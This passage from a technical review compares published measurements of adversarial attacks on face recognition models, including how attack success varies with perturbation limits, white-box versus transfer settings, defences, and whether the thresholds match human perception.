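Sometimes the limit comes from the system under attack. Huang et al. describe an employee who wants an outsider to pass the company's face scanner and submits an altered photo of the outsider as a new picture of the employee. An administrator looks at the photo, and the software checks that it resembles the employee's existing photos. Aliyun, the cloud service in their example, recommends a similarity threshold of 69% for this check. Their altered photo scored 72%, 73% and 69% against three existing photos. The outsider's face then matched the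 altered photo at 70%, above the default search threshold of 67.87%. The scores show that one photo passed the software's checks, but they don't measure what the administrator would notice.

### The values on one scale

Li and colleagues call noise easy to see at an RMSE of 2. On the same scale, all the other settings in the first table start or end above that value. The closest to it is the AdvFaces setting for dodging, at 2.8, and the furthest is the MI-FGSM baseline, at about 12.5.

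Under an L∞ limit, the RMSE depends on how much of the limit an attack uses. FGSM uses nearly all of it, so a limit of 8 gives an RMSE close to 8, twice what Yang and colleagues allow in the L2 tests of the same benchmark. The MI-FGSM baseline's RMSE is 78% of its limit. At that ratio, a limit of 8 would give an RMSE of about 6.2, and a limit of 5 would give about 3.9. An RMSE of 2 would require a limit of about 2.6.

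Li and colleagues' work does not support calling a limit of 8 or 16 imperceptible. If their judgement holds for other faces, most of these thresholds allow visible noise. However, their value of 2 is based on one face, and RMSE does not measure where the changes fall, so this does not prove that people can see all of these attacks.

### One conventional value for everyone?

The main argument for a shared ε is that it lets teams compare attacks without rerunning each other's code, as long as they also use the same models, photos and match thresholds. A fixed value also stops a team from seeing its results first and then reporting the ε that makes its method look best. For these purposes it hardly matters whether the chosen value, such as an L∞ limit of 8, corresponds to anything in human vision.

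Readers go wrong when they treat the conventional threshold as a fact about human vision. Sen and colleagues explain that researchers will count attacks a human inspector would catch if the threshold is too large, and dismiss attacks that would get past an inspector if it is too small. They set out to test the hypothesis that people notice a change once its norm passes a certain limit, but even that hypothesis allows the limit to differ from image to image. Kilany and Mahfouz likewise write that the imperceptible amount varies from one person to another. Using a single ε for every face therefore assumes more than using a norm does.

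Using the same threshold value does not by itself make results repeatable, either. Parlayıcı and colleagues found two papers that tested the same method on the same dataset with the same nominal match thresholds, yet their results for one model differed by as much as 23.7 percentage points. They attribute this to differences in how photos are prepared across papers. A common ε could have the same problem.

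Publishing a success curve avoids much of the dispute, because the curve includes the conventional value along with all the others. Yang and colleagues publish curves for white-box attacks. Curves take more computing time, which may be one reason their black-box tests use fixed budgets. In those tests, they attack each of 15 models with perturbations computed on the others, using several methods and up to 100 steps per photo, and a curve would multiply that work by the number of thresholds.

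## How does success change with the threshold when the attacker knows the model?

When the attacker knows the model, the success rate can rise from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of perturbation thresholds. In the largest set of white-box measurements on undefended face models, the midpoint of this rise is below 2 grey levels, far under the common L∞ limits of 8 and 16. Other published results differ, in one case by a factor of about ten, on how large a change an attack needs.

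### The success curve as a distribution

Call the minimum perturbation for the i-th pair of photos mᵢ. The attack succeeds under a limit ε whenever mᵢ is no larger than ε, so:

success rate(ε) = (number of pairs with mᵢ ≤ ε) ÷ N

This curve is the cumulative distribution function of the minima. It crosses 50% at the median minimum. Between two thresholds, it rises by the share of pairs whose minimum lies between them, so it is steepest where the minima cluster.

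Li and colleagues published a small set of values that shows this. They recorded the noise level (the RMSE in grey levels) at which each of four attackers could first impersonate each of ten targets. The 40 values run from 1.23 to 5.96, and counting them gives a success curve:

| RMSE limit | Successful impersonations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 55% |
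| 2.5 | 31 of 40 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 35 of 40 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 40 of 40 | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2 grey levels more than quadruples the success rate, because 17 of the 40 values lie in that range. Raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 12.5 percentage points.

Reading the curve this way assumes that an attack that works under one limit also works under every larger one. Real algorithms such as FGSM can violate this assumption. A larger ε makes FGSM's single step longer, and the direction computed at the original photo becomes less reliable as the photo moves further away. A better attack might also succeed with smaller perturbations, so the true curve can lie to the left of a measured one, but never to the right.

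### Finding each minimum by binary search

Yang and colleagues first raise ε in steps until the attack succeeds. This gives them one limit that is too small and one that is large enough. They then run the attack at the midpoint and keep the half of the interval in which failure turns to success. Suppose that the minimum for a pair is 1.53 grey levels, and that the attack has failed at 1 and succeeded at 2:

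| Limit tried | Result | The minimum lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Fails | 1.5 and 2 |
| 1.75 | Succeeds | 1.5 and 1.75 |
| 1.625 | Succeeds | 1.5 and 1.625 |
| 1.5625 | Succeeds | 1.5 and 1.5625 |

Each test halves the interval, so the benchmark's ten tests reduce an interval of one grey level to about a thousandth of a level. Each test is a complete attack, which takes 20 steps for the basic iterative method (BIM, the plain iterative form of FGSM).

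Finding the smallest successful perturbation for each pair takes about as much computation as running the attack at ten fixed limits. The success rate at any limit is then the share of pairs whose minimum does not exceed it. A sweep over fixed limits, such as the six from 8 to 32 grey levels that Parlayıcı and colleagues use for transfer attacks, gives the success rate only at those limits.

For the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), the binary search tunes c, the weight on fooling the model, because the attack has no ε to search over. The size of the resulting perturbation then serves as the minimum.

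### Impersonating one of 2,622 people

In 2020, Li and colleagues attacked VGG-Face, a 39-layer network that identifies the person in a photo from a fixed list of 2,622 celebrities. The dataset has about 1,000 photos of each. The network gives every name a probability and outputs the most probable one, so there is no match threshold. An impersonation succeeds when the network outputs the victim's name.

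The attack is BIM, stopped at its first success. The noise level it needs varies widely between victims. Starting from one photo of the writer Michael Crichton, it needed a level of 0.88 to reach one man on the list, 1.65 for a second and 2.26 for a third.

To average over many people, Li and colleagues picked 100 at random, had each impersonate the other 99, and repeated this ten times, for a total of 99,000 attempts. The success rate was 10.4% at an RMSE limit of 1.5 and 39.9% at a limit of 2. About 30% of the pairs therefore need an RMSE between 1.5 and 2, and 60% need more than 2, the level above which Li and colleagues find the noise easy to see.

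From this they conclude that impersonating an arbitrary person imperceptibly is hard. The conclusion depends heavily on the limit, because the success rate climbs steeply around 2. In the set of 40 impersonations, it is 55% at a limit of 2 and 87.5% at a limit of 3, so far more of these attacks would count as imperceptible if viewers overlooked noise up to 3.

Individual attackers' success rates also varied widely around the average. With a limit of 2, a young white woman could impersonate 58% of the other people on the list, a young Asian man 17.7% and a young Indian man 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the dataset, which contains more white people than people of other races. If each figure comes from a single photo of the attacker, as the set-up implies, lighting and pose may also have contributed.

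To study such differences more systematically, they labelled four groups by hand: 100 young white men, 100 young white women, 100 older white men and 69 young black men. The young white men were always the attackers.

- With a limit of 1.5, they impersonated one another 25.65% of the time, against 10.4% for random pairs.
- With a limit of 2, they succeeded about 40% of the time against the women and against the older men.
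- With the same limit of 2, they succeeded 31.85% of the time against the young black men.

Resemblance helps the attacker. Li and colleagues also infer that VGG-Face relies more on colour than on shape or texture. The evidence for that is weaker, because the group tests included no black attackers and the make-up of the training data could produce the same gap.

### One perturbation for several photos

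An attacker at a real camera cannot compute a new perturbation for each frame, so Li and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that makes the network output the victim's name for several photos of the same attacker. Their program adds up the losses for all the photos and stops only when the attack succeeds on every photo.

| Photos that one perturbation must work on | Success rate at an RMSE limit of 2 | Noise level in the Crichton example |
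|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9% | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 7.89 |

Requiring both photos to succeed explains only part of this fall. If each photo had an independent 39.9% chance of success, both would succeed about 16% of the time, which is seven times the measured rate. The rest of the fall presumably occurs because one pattern of pixel changes has to work on faces in different poses. In the Crichton example, each additional photo roughly doubles the noise the attack needs, so the minimum rises well above the limit of 2.

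### Fifteen models in one benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested verification on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard photo collection with 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 of different people. They attacked 15 undefended models and found the median minimum perturbation for each. The table gives the lowest and highest of the 15 medians, in grey levels. MIM is their name for MI-FGSM.

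| Attack | Dodging, RMSE | Impersonation, RMSE | Dodging, L∞ | Impersonation, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.73–1.53 | 0.53–1.17 | 1.31–2.64 | 0.97–2.14 |
| BIM | 0.58–0.91 | 0.41–0.73 | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 |
| MIM | 0.62–0.98 | 0.44–0.81 | 1.12–1.91 | 0.80–1.50 |
| C&W | 0.54–0.85 | 0.39–0.71 | – | – |

The three stronger attacks fool every model on half of the pairs with an RMSE below 1 or an L∞ norm below 2. The choice of attack affects the perturbation needed about as much as the choice of model. For dodging on ResNet50, one of the larger networks, the median perturbation falls from 1.53 with FGSM to 0.79 with C&W.

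Yang and colleagues also tested defences. Some alter the photo before the model sees it, by JPEG compression, by cutting the number of brightness levels, or by resizing and padding it at random. Others use adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked photos. These are the medians for BIM, again in grey levels:

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Dodging, L∞ | Impersonation, L∞ | Dodging, RMSE | Impersonation, RMSE |
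|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| Adversarial training (four other versions) | 85.0–88.9% | 9.83–9.89 | 10.02–12.69 | 1.72–2.31 | 2.34–2.64 |

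Adversarial training moves the L∞ curve far to the right, to a median of about 10, but the gain in RMSE is much smaller. For dodging, the lowest median among adversarially trained models is 5.5 times the highest among undefended ones in L∞, but only 1.9 times in RMSE. Yang and colleagues trained the PGD-AT and TRADES models against L∞ attacks with a limit of 8, so the protection is strongest for the measure used in training. An attack that can make large changes in a few places needs much less change overall to succeed.

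The protection also costs accuracy. A model that is wrong about 9% of unaltered pairs starts its success curve above zero.

JPEG compression seems to help against BIM but not against C&W, whose median RMSE for dodging is 0.75, well within the range measured without a defence. Measuring the curve only with BIM would have overstated the value of this defence.

### Why a limit of 8 cannot separate undefended models

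For dodging with BIM, the medians of the undefended models run from 1.06 grey levels for SphereFace to 1.78 for CosFace-IR. A limit of 1.5 falls between them, so the attack fools SphereFace on more than half of the pairs and CosFace-IR on fewer than half. A limit of 8 is more than four times the larger median. Unless a model has an unusually long tail of resistant photos, nearly every pair has already reached its minimum by then, and both models score close to 100%. (The median alone guarantees only 50%, so this is an inference. In Li and colleagues' 40 impersonations, the most resistant case needed three times the median.)

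A white-box test at 8 can still show that adversarial training works, since a median of about 10 implies a success rate below 50%. But it would hide any finding that depends on differences between the undefended models. For instance, Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture affects its robustness more than the loss function used to train it. Their results for dodging with BIM support this, since the medians span 0.61 grey levels across eight models with the same loss but various architectures, and 0.37 across five models with one architecture and various losses. For impersonation, varying the architecture gives the smaller span, 0.32 compared with 0.49.

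A study of medical image classifiers seems to have the same problem. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports white-box success between 93.1% and 94.1% for convolutional networks, and between 99.5% and 100% for vision transformers, at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. The paper interprets the flat curve as evidence that perturbation size and attack success are largely unrelated. A simpler explanation is that the smallest limit was already past the steep part of the curve. Testing that would require limits below 2/255.

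### Why two studies disagree about impersonation

Most impersonations in Li and colleagues' random pairs need an RMSE above 2. In Yang and colleagues' tests, BIM succeeds in half of its impersonations with an RMSE between 0.41 and 0.73, roughly a third to a fifth as much. No experiment has isolated the cause of this difference, so the explanation below is inferred from the two set-ups.

The main reason is probably that the tasks differ. On VGG-Face, the victim's name has to score higher than 2,621 others, including the attacker's own. Verification is easier because the altered photo only has to come within the match threshold of one photo of the victim, even if it still matches the attacker as well.

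Rounding to whole grey levels should also raise Li and colleagues' figures, because their attack can reach an RMSE of 0.5 only if it leaves at least three-quarters of the values unchanged. Yang and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, can spread changes of half a level across the whole face.

Using a weaker attack does not bring the median RMSE close to 2. Even FGSM, the weakest attack in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, has a median of at most 1.17 for impersonation. Some of their values are probably too high, because they accept the first perturbation that works and do not search for a smaller one.

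The difference in resolution probably has the opposite effect. VGG-Face normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, while the benchmark starts from crops of 112 × 112. A larger image gives the attack more values to adjust, so it should not need a larger change per value. VGG-Face is also a different network from the 15 in the benchmark.

The two studies don't show whether white-box impersonation is hard or easy in general, because each result applies only to the task tested. A border gate that compares a traveller with one passport photo is closer to the task in which half of the attacks succeed below an RMSE of 1.

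### Impersonation against dodging

In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, impersonation needs a smaller median change than dodging for 14 of the 15 models, with FaceNet the only exception. Yet they write that impersonation is harder than dodging, which is also the usual view in the surveys.

More recent measurements suggest a reason. The master's thesis *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, University of Turku, 2026) tested attacks on a FaceNet-type network with 200 pairs of the same person and 200 pairs of different people. The system judged all 400 pairs correctly before the attack, so every curve starts at zero. The perturbation limits range from 0.26 to 1.28 grey levels, converted from the thesis's pixel scale of −1 to 1. PGD is an iterative attack much like BIM, and the thesis ran it with seven steps.

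| L∞ limit (grey levels) | FGSM, dodging | FGSM, impersonation | PGD, dodging | PGD, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.51 | 14.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.77 | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.02 | 31.5% | 62.5% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 1.28 | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

Impersonation succeeds more often than dodging in every row. The match threshold was a cosine similarity of about 0.227. Before the attack, the average similarity was 0.607 for two images of the same person and −0.009 for images of two different people. To reach the threshold, a dodging attack therefore has to lower the similarity by 0.38 on average, while an impersonation attack has to raise it by only 0.24.

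A stricter match threshold would narrow or reverse this difference, and results for the benchmark's FaceNet model fit that account. Its threshold is stricter, at a cosine of about 0.42, and its BIM medians are 1.17 grey levels for dodging and 1.31 for impersonation. In Mahmoudifar's sweep, which uses a laxer threshold, PGD reaches 50% success at about 1.28 grey levels for dodging and, by interpolation, at about 0.7 for impersonation. Dodging is slightly harder under the laxer threshold and impersonation much easier, as one would expect. The two models were trained differently, however, so the threshold may not be the whole cause. The threshold value alone also can't explain which attack is easier. AM-IR, another model in the benchmark, has an even stricter threshold than FaceNet, yet impersonation is still easier than dodging on it. The scores that a model typically gives to matching and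 non-matching pairs must matter too.

With 200 pairs of each kind, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, too small to explain the 33-point gap in the last row. A more serious limitation is that the attack changes the cropped face in memory, after detection and alignment. If the crop holds whole grey levels, saving it as an 8-bit file would erase every change made at the smallest limit, so the first row describes the network's sensitivity rather than an attack with a real file.

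Processing the photo can shift such a curve, though the evidence is mixed. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut PGD's overall success at the largest limit from 66% to 40.25%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut it to 49%. Mahmoudifar notes that the attack did not account for these defences and that an attacker who did might get round them. In tests by Li and colleagues, VGG-Face still identified all 100 altered photos as the victim after average, median and Wiener filtering. This is surprising because the attack stops at its first success, so the perturbation should be barely strong enough to work.

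### A sweep at 5, 10, 15 and 20

Wang, Xian and colleagues ran a much coarser sweep in 2023, on 7,484 LFW photos with ArcFace as the target. They set two match thresholds by the false accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. A rate of 1% gave a threshold of 27.25%, and a rate of 0.1% gave a stricter one of 31.99%. Each cell below lists the success rate at the laxer threshold first.

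| L∞ limit | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% / 0.01% | 0.05% / 0.08% | 0.11% / 0.24% | 0.41% / 0.90% | 0.84% / 1.72% |
| 10 | 0.05% / 0.08% | 29.52% / 38.05% | 25.61% / 34.01% | 42.28% / 50.25% | 82.83% / 87.44% |
| 15 | 0.25% / 0.83% | 44.00% / 50.44% | 35.26% / 42.35% | 70.22% / 76.96% | 96.85% / 98.32% |
| 20 | 2.15% / 5.17% | 76.86% / 83.03% | 69.08% / 76.76% | 83.24% / 88.03% | 99.47% / 99.80% |

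The attacks are evidently dodging attacks, because the stricter match threshold raises their success rate in every cell but one. The exception, FGSM at a limit of 5, is a difference of one or two photos. The match threshold matters most in the middle of the curve. The stricter threshold adds 8.5 points for BIM at a limit of 10, but only a third of a point for DIM at 20, where almost every attack already succeeds.

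These curves reach the same success rates at much larger perturbations than those in the benchmark. On Yang and colleagues' ArcFace model, the median perturbation for dodging with BIM is 1.53 grey levels. Here BIM passes 50% success only at about 15 grey levels, or a little above. If the percentages here are cosines, the match threshold cannot explain the difference, because the benchmark's threshold for ArcFace corresponds to a cosine of 0.284, which lies between the two used here.

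Coarse steps explain part of the difference. The iterative attacks changed values by 5 grey levels at a time, so under a limit of 5 each value could only stay the same or change by the full limit. Wang, Xian and colleagues acknowledge that smaller and more numerous steps might raise the success rates slightly. But FGSM takes a single step of size ε in both studies. It fools the benchmark's ArcFace on half of the pairs at ε = 1.97, but succeeds on at most 5.17% in Wang, Xian and colleagues' study at ε = 20, so something besides step size must contribute to the difference.

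Resizing may have weakened the perturbation. Wang, Xian and colleagues worked with faces of 256 × 256 pixels, and ArcFace usually takes 112 × 112. The results for DIM fit this guess. DIM computes its perturbation on randomly resized copies of the photo, which should make the perturbation less sensitive to resizing. At a limit of 10, it succeeds about twice as often as MIM. The attacks may also have optimised a different quantity from the similarity score that decided success.

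The discrepancy weakens the case for building their detector around a limit of 5, where they put the success rate below 1%. DIM already exceeds 1% at the stricter threshold. Their main detection tests also used faces from attacks with steps of one grey level, which the sweep did not measure. If the benchmark's medians are more accurate for an attacker with full access to ArcFace, a limit of 5 is enough to fool ArcFace on most photos, and it would be worth catching weaker attacks than the detector was built for.

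## How does success change with the threshold when the attacker does not know the model?

An attacker who cannot inspect the target model usually needs a much larger perturbation, so the success curve shifts to the right. For undefended models, the white-box curve finishes rising well below the common L∞ limits of 8 and 16 grey levels, but a transfer curve can be just starting to rise at 8 and midway through its rise at 16. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran one transfer attack at both limits, it succeeded 3.2% of the time at 8 and 59.6% at 16.

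### Why transfer needs a larger change

A gradient attack uses a network's gradients to find the direction of change in each pixel value that most helps the attack. A white-box attack computes these directions on the target network, while a transfer attack computes them on a substitute, and for many pixel values they differ from the target's.

A rough calculation shows what this disagreement costs. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the target's distance D changes with the i-th pixel value. If an attack moves all M values by ε in the right direction, D changes by about ε × (|g₁| + … + |g_M|). Now suppose the substitute gives the right direction only for values that carry a share a of that sum. The other values work against the attack, which leaves:

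change in D ≈ ε × (2a − 1) × (|g₁| + … + |g_M|)

With a = 55% (an invented figure), the effect is a tenth of the white-box effect, so ε has to be ten times as large to match it. With a = 50%, the attack has no effect. The formula holds only for small changes and a single step, but it explains why a transfer attack can work and still need a much larger ε than a white-box attack.

Yang and colleagues think the disagreement between models is worse for faces than for everyday objects. They argue that ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on similar regions of a picture. Their heat maps for several leading face models, however, highlight different parts of the same face. A perturbation aimed at the regions one model relies on may therefore miss the regions another relies on.

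Attackers can reduce the problem in several ways. MI-FGSM adds a running total of past gradients to each new one, so the quirks of any single step have less influence. Attacking several substitute models at once favours the directions they share. Yang and colleagues' method, landmark-guided cutout, blanks four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at every step, which stops the perturbation from depending on one region. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, argue that existing methods often neglect another source of variety, diverse initialisations of the substitute model.

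In a transfer attack, the attacker also doesn't know when to stop, because they don't get the target's answers. The safe choice is to use all of ε on every photo. White-box attacks and attacks that query the target can stop early, once the target gives the wrong answer. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found that people notice attacks that use all of ε much more easily.

### A sweep over six limits

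Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM dodging attacks for 50 steps on 300 photos from FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs. The success rates are averages over four target networks (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace), each attacked using the other three as surrogates. They set the match thresholds to accept 1% of pairs of different people. The last column is calculated from their success rates.

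| L∞ limit (grey levels) | Success rate | Rise per grey level since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 0.4 points (from zero) |
| 12 | 25.2% | 5.5 points |
| 16 | 59.6% | 8.6 points |
| 21 | 84.5% | 5.0 points |
| 26 | 93.2% | 1.7 points |
| 32 | 96.3% | 0.5 points |

The success rate starts at zero because the test compares each altered photo with its own original, and an unaltered photo matches itself perfectly. The rate rises by 0.4 percentage points per grey level up to a limit of 8, then climbs steeply from 8 to 21, by an average of 6.3 points per level. Above 21, the increase slows to 1.1 points per level. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, since the steep part could begin anywhere between 8 and 12.

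Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 multiplies the success rate by almost 19, but doubling it again to 32 multiplies the rate by only 1.6. With 300 photos, the margin of error in the middle of the curve is at most about 6 percentage points, too small to change this pattern.

The average may hide large differences between targets. A mean of 3.2% over four networks could come from 12.8% on one and 0% on the other three. If all the remaining failures at a limit of 32 came from one network, the attack would succeed against that network about 85% of the time. FaceNet seems harder to fool than average. In another experiment at a limit of 16, MI-FGSM fooled it 47.0% of the time, while the four-network averages in the separate FFHQ runs at that limit are between 54.8% and 60.1%. Averaging curves that rise at different places also makes the combined curve less steep than the individual ones.

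Interpolating the sweep gives a 50% success rate at a limit of about 14.9. In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, the same attack fools FaceNet, MobileFace and an IR-SE50 network on half of the dodging pairs at limits between 1.28 and 1.62, so the transfer attack needs a limit roughly ten times as large.

Part of that factor comes from the scoring, though. Yang and colleagues compare the altered face with a different photo of the same person, so the similarity starts well below 1. With the average similarity and match threshold in Mahmoudifar's thesis, an attack that had to start from 1 would need to push the similarity down about twice as far. If that holds here, not knowing the model might account for a factor of five and the choice of reference photo for the other two. (The true split is unknown, since nobody has run both tests on the same networks and photos.)

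### What a steep curve does to small differences

On the steep part of the curve, small changes in a test produce large changes in the success rate. Parlayıcı and colleagues' main FFHQ run, with 1,000 photos, gives 54.8% at a limit of 16, about 5 points less than the sweep. Lowering the limit by half a grey level would have the same effect. On 150 celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, the same attack at the same limit succeeds 72.3% of the time, a rate that the FFHQ sweep would reach at a limit between 18 and 19.

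All of these success rates come from whole photos shrunk to the network's input size. The same photos have lower success rates when the system first aligns and crops the face, and the size of that drop varies with the threshold.

Success also depends on how the attack distributes its change across the image. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this with one attack algorithm and a mean limit of 16 in every version. Half of the versions gave every pixel the same limit, and the other half weighted the limits towards the face. They also compared a fine-grained perturbation with a smooth one, computed on a 64 × 64 grid and then enlarged.

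| Limits | Fine-grained | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every pixel | 60.1% | 41.3% |
| Weighted towards the face, peak 32 | 92.9% | 91.8% |

Weighting towards the face raises success about as much as raising a uniform limit from 16 to 26. It doesn't beat a uniform limit of 32, which reaches 96.3% success in the sweep and allows at least as much change at every pixel.

Parlayıcı and colleagues' own attack with per-pixel limits changes pixels by at most 26 grey levels and succeeds 92.9% of the time. MI-FGSM with a uniform limit of 26 succeeds 93.2% of the time, so the two attacks look about equal when success is plotted against the L∞ norm, but not when it is plotted against RMSE. The attack with per-pixel limits has an RMSE of about 9.9, roughly half the 20 or so that MI-FGSM would have if it uses the same share of its limit as it does at 16.

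### One limit for 210 pairs of models

Yang and colleagues' benchmark covers far more models but uses only one limit for each norm, 8 for L∞ and 4 for normalised L2. They used each of their 15 undefended models as the substitute for the other 14, giving 210 combinations, and tested both dodging and impersonation. They present the results as heat maps with one cell for each combination.

Several patterns stand out to them:

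- Attacks transfer well between models with similar architectures, and also between some models trained with similar loss functions.
- Small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet are easy targets.
- Perturbations computed on FaceNet transfer worst, which they link to its different architecture and training.
- Landmark-guided cutout raises success above FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM.

They also find that attacks transfer about equally well under the two norms. The choice of limits may explain this. For dodging, the limits of 8 and 4 are both roughly four to seven times the median perturbation that MI-FGSM needs in their white-box tests under the corresponding norm, so they give the attacker about the same advantage.

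Results at a single limit show which attack or model does better there, but give little indication of how much better it is. Suppose a new attack needs exactly 4 grey levels less than MI-FGSM on every photo. If MI-FGSM follows Parlayıcı and colleagues' sweep, the new attack's success rate is 22 percentage points higher at a limit of 8, 34 points higher at 12 and only 2 points higher at 28. A benchmark run only at 28 would therefore show almost no improvement. If the curves of two attacks cross, which one does better also depends on the limit, and tests at a single limit cannot reveal that.

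The heat maps also cannot show whether a model resists transfer at every limit or whether attack success begins to rise just above 8, a difference that matters a lot to a defender.

### Success against image quality in AdvFaces

Deb and colleagues (2019) computed all their attacks on FaceNet, then tested the altered images on SphereFace, ArcFace and two commercial systems. The match thresholds accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. AdvFaces used ε = 3.0 for dodging and ε = 8.0 for impersonation.

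| Attack and task | FaceNet | SphereFace | ArcFace | Commercial A | Commercial B | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFaces, dodging | 99.67% | 97.22% | 64.53% | 82.98% | 60.71% | 0.95 |
| PGD, dodging | 99.70% | 99.34% | 33.25% | 18.74% | 1.49% | 0.29 |
| FGSM, dodging | 99.96% | 98.71% | 35.30% | 32.48% | 18.75% | 0.25 |
| AdvFaces, impersonation | 20.85% | 20.19% | 24.30% | 20.75% | 19.85% | 0.92 |
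| PGD, impersonation | 76.79% | 9.03% | 19.50% | 1.76% | 12.49% | 0.77 |
| FGSM, impersonation | 13.04% | 2.34% | 8.34% | 1.40% | 4.67% | 0.48 |

In the PGD dodging row, the same image files succeed almost always against SphereFace, some of the time against ArcFace and almost never against the second commercial system. Whether a perturbation is large enough to transfer therefore depends on the target.

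Deb and colleagues chose the impersonation threshold, ε = 8.0, from a curve of success rate against structural similarity (SSIM). At that threshold, the success rate averages 21% across the four unseen systems. They add that with a high ε the altered face may contain features of both the attacker and the victim, which is a more serious failure than visible noise if the aim is to look unchanged.

The dodging result does not belong on that curve. Its average over the same four systems is 76% at ε = 3.0, so adding it would suggest that a larger ε makes attacks less successful. The trade-off also applies only within one method. AdvFaces has a higher dodging success rate than PGD and FGSM on ArcFace and both commercial systems, while keeping a much higher SSIM.

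AdvFaces has no higher an impersonation rate on FaceNet, the network it was trained against, than on the systems it was not trained against. Its low rates must therefore come mostly from the generator or its training, not from poor transfer. PGD shows the more usual pattern, with its rate falling from 76.79% on FaceNet to between 1.76% and 19.50% on the other systems.

Impersonation plausibly suffers more than dodging when the attacker doesn't know the model, because a perturbation computed on a substitute moves the target model's embedding of the image in a partly random direction. Almost any direction leads away from the owner, which is enough for dodging, but very few lead towards a chosen victim. This would explain how impersonation can be harder, as Yang and colleagues state, even though it usually needs the smaller change in their white-box medians.

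### Transfer tests from 2025

*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents RobFace, a set of ready-made altered photos for testing a system without computing an attack. Zhang and Sun generated candidate photos on one network, an iResNet trained with the ArcFace loss. They then used a genetic algorithm to select about 1.6% of them, so that five recognition systems' scores on the selected photos would track those systems' results under white-box PGD. Across all nine systems tested, including those five, the correlation between RobFace scores and white-box results is 0.92 for L∞ perturbations and 0.97 for L2.

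Zhang and Sun report one RobFace score per system for each norm, so their results do not show how success changes with the threshold. The score counts errors on same-person and different-person pairs together, which mixes dodging with impersonation. The selection also affects the score directly, because it favours images that fool many systems. A 40% failure rate on RobFace would therefore not mean that an ordinary transfer attack succeeds 40% of the time at that limit. The suite is better suited to ranking systems, but even the ranking is affected by the selection, because five of the nine systems were used to choose the images.

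In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe a competition that also relied on transfer. They computed attacks on a public ArcFace model and used them against the entrants' systems. The private test contained 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The organisers withheld the attack parameters so that entrants could not tune a defence to them. Without ε, the scores cannot be plotted against the threshold. Two of the four methods in the private test make conspicuous changes: one draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other alters the most significant bits of the pixel values.

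### Do transfer curves have the same shape as white-box ones?

The transfer curve is much flatter per grey level. The dodging success rate of Mahmoudifar's white-box PGD attack rises by about 41 percentage points per grey level, five times as much as in the steepest part of Parlayıcı and colleagues' sweep. But a curve that rises over a range ten times as wide will look flat on the same axis, so a fairer comparison is the ratio of the limit that gives 75% success to the limit that gives 25%. The values below are interpolated from the published rates.

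| Measurement | Task | Limit for 25% | Limit for 75% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, white-box (RMSE) | Impersonation | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Mahmoudifar, white-box PGD (L∞) | Impersonation | 0.42 | 1.09 | 2.6 |
| Wang, Xian and colleagues, MI-FGSM on ArcFace (L∞) | Dodging | 7.9 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues, transfer (L∞) | Dodging | 12.0 | 19.1 | 1.6 |

In every row, raising the limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 takes the attack from failing on most photos to succeeding on most. On this evidence, an attacker who does not know the model needs a much higher limit, but going from mostly failing to mostly succeeding takes no larger a factor. The transfer ratio may be somewhat low because every photo in that test starts at a similarity of 1, which removes one source of variation between photos.

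Although Wang, Xian and colleagues targeted ArcFace, their limits are close to those of a transfer attack, perhaps because resizing weakened the perturbations.

The table's only transfer curve is for dodging. If impersonation depends on hitting a small region of the target's embedding space, its transfer curve could level off well below 100%, however large ε becomes. Testing this would require repeating Parlayıcı and colleagues' sweep for impersonation, with the same substitutes and targets.

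## Do the thresholds match what people can see?

The thresholds only loosely match what people can see. In one experiment, viewers noticed the change in 39% of image pairs altered within an L∞ limit of 8 grey levels. How soon people notice a change also depends on where it is in the picture and how they are looking. Some pixel norms still rank pictures fairly well from faint to obvious changes, but ranking them is less demanding than identifying the point where a change becomes visible.

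### Asking people to spot altered faces

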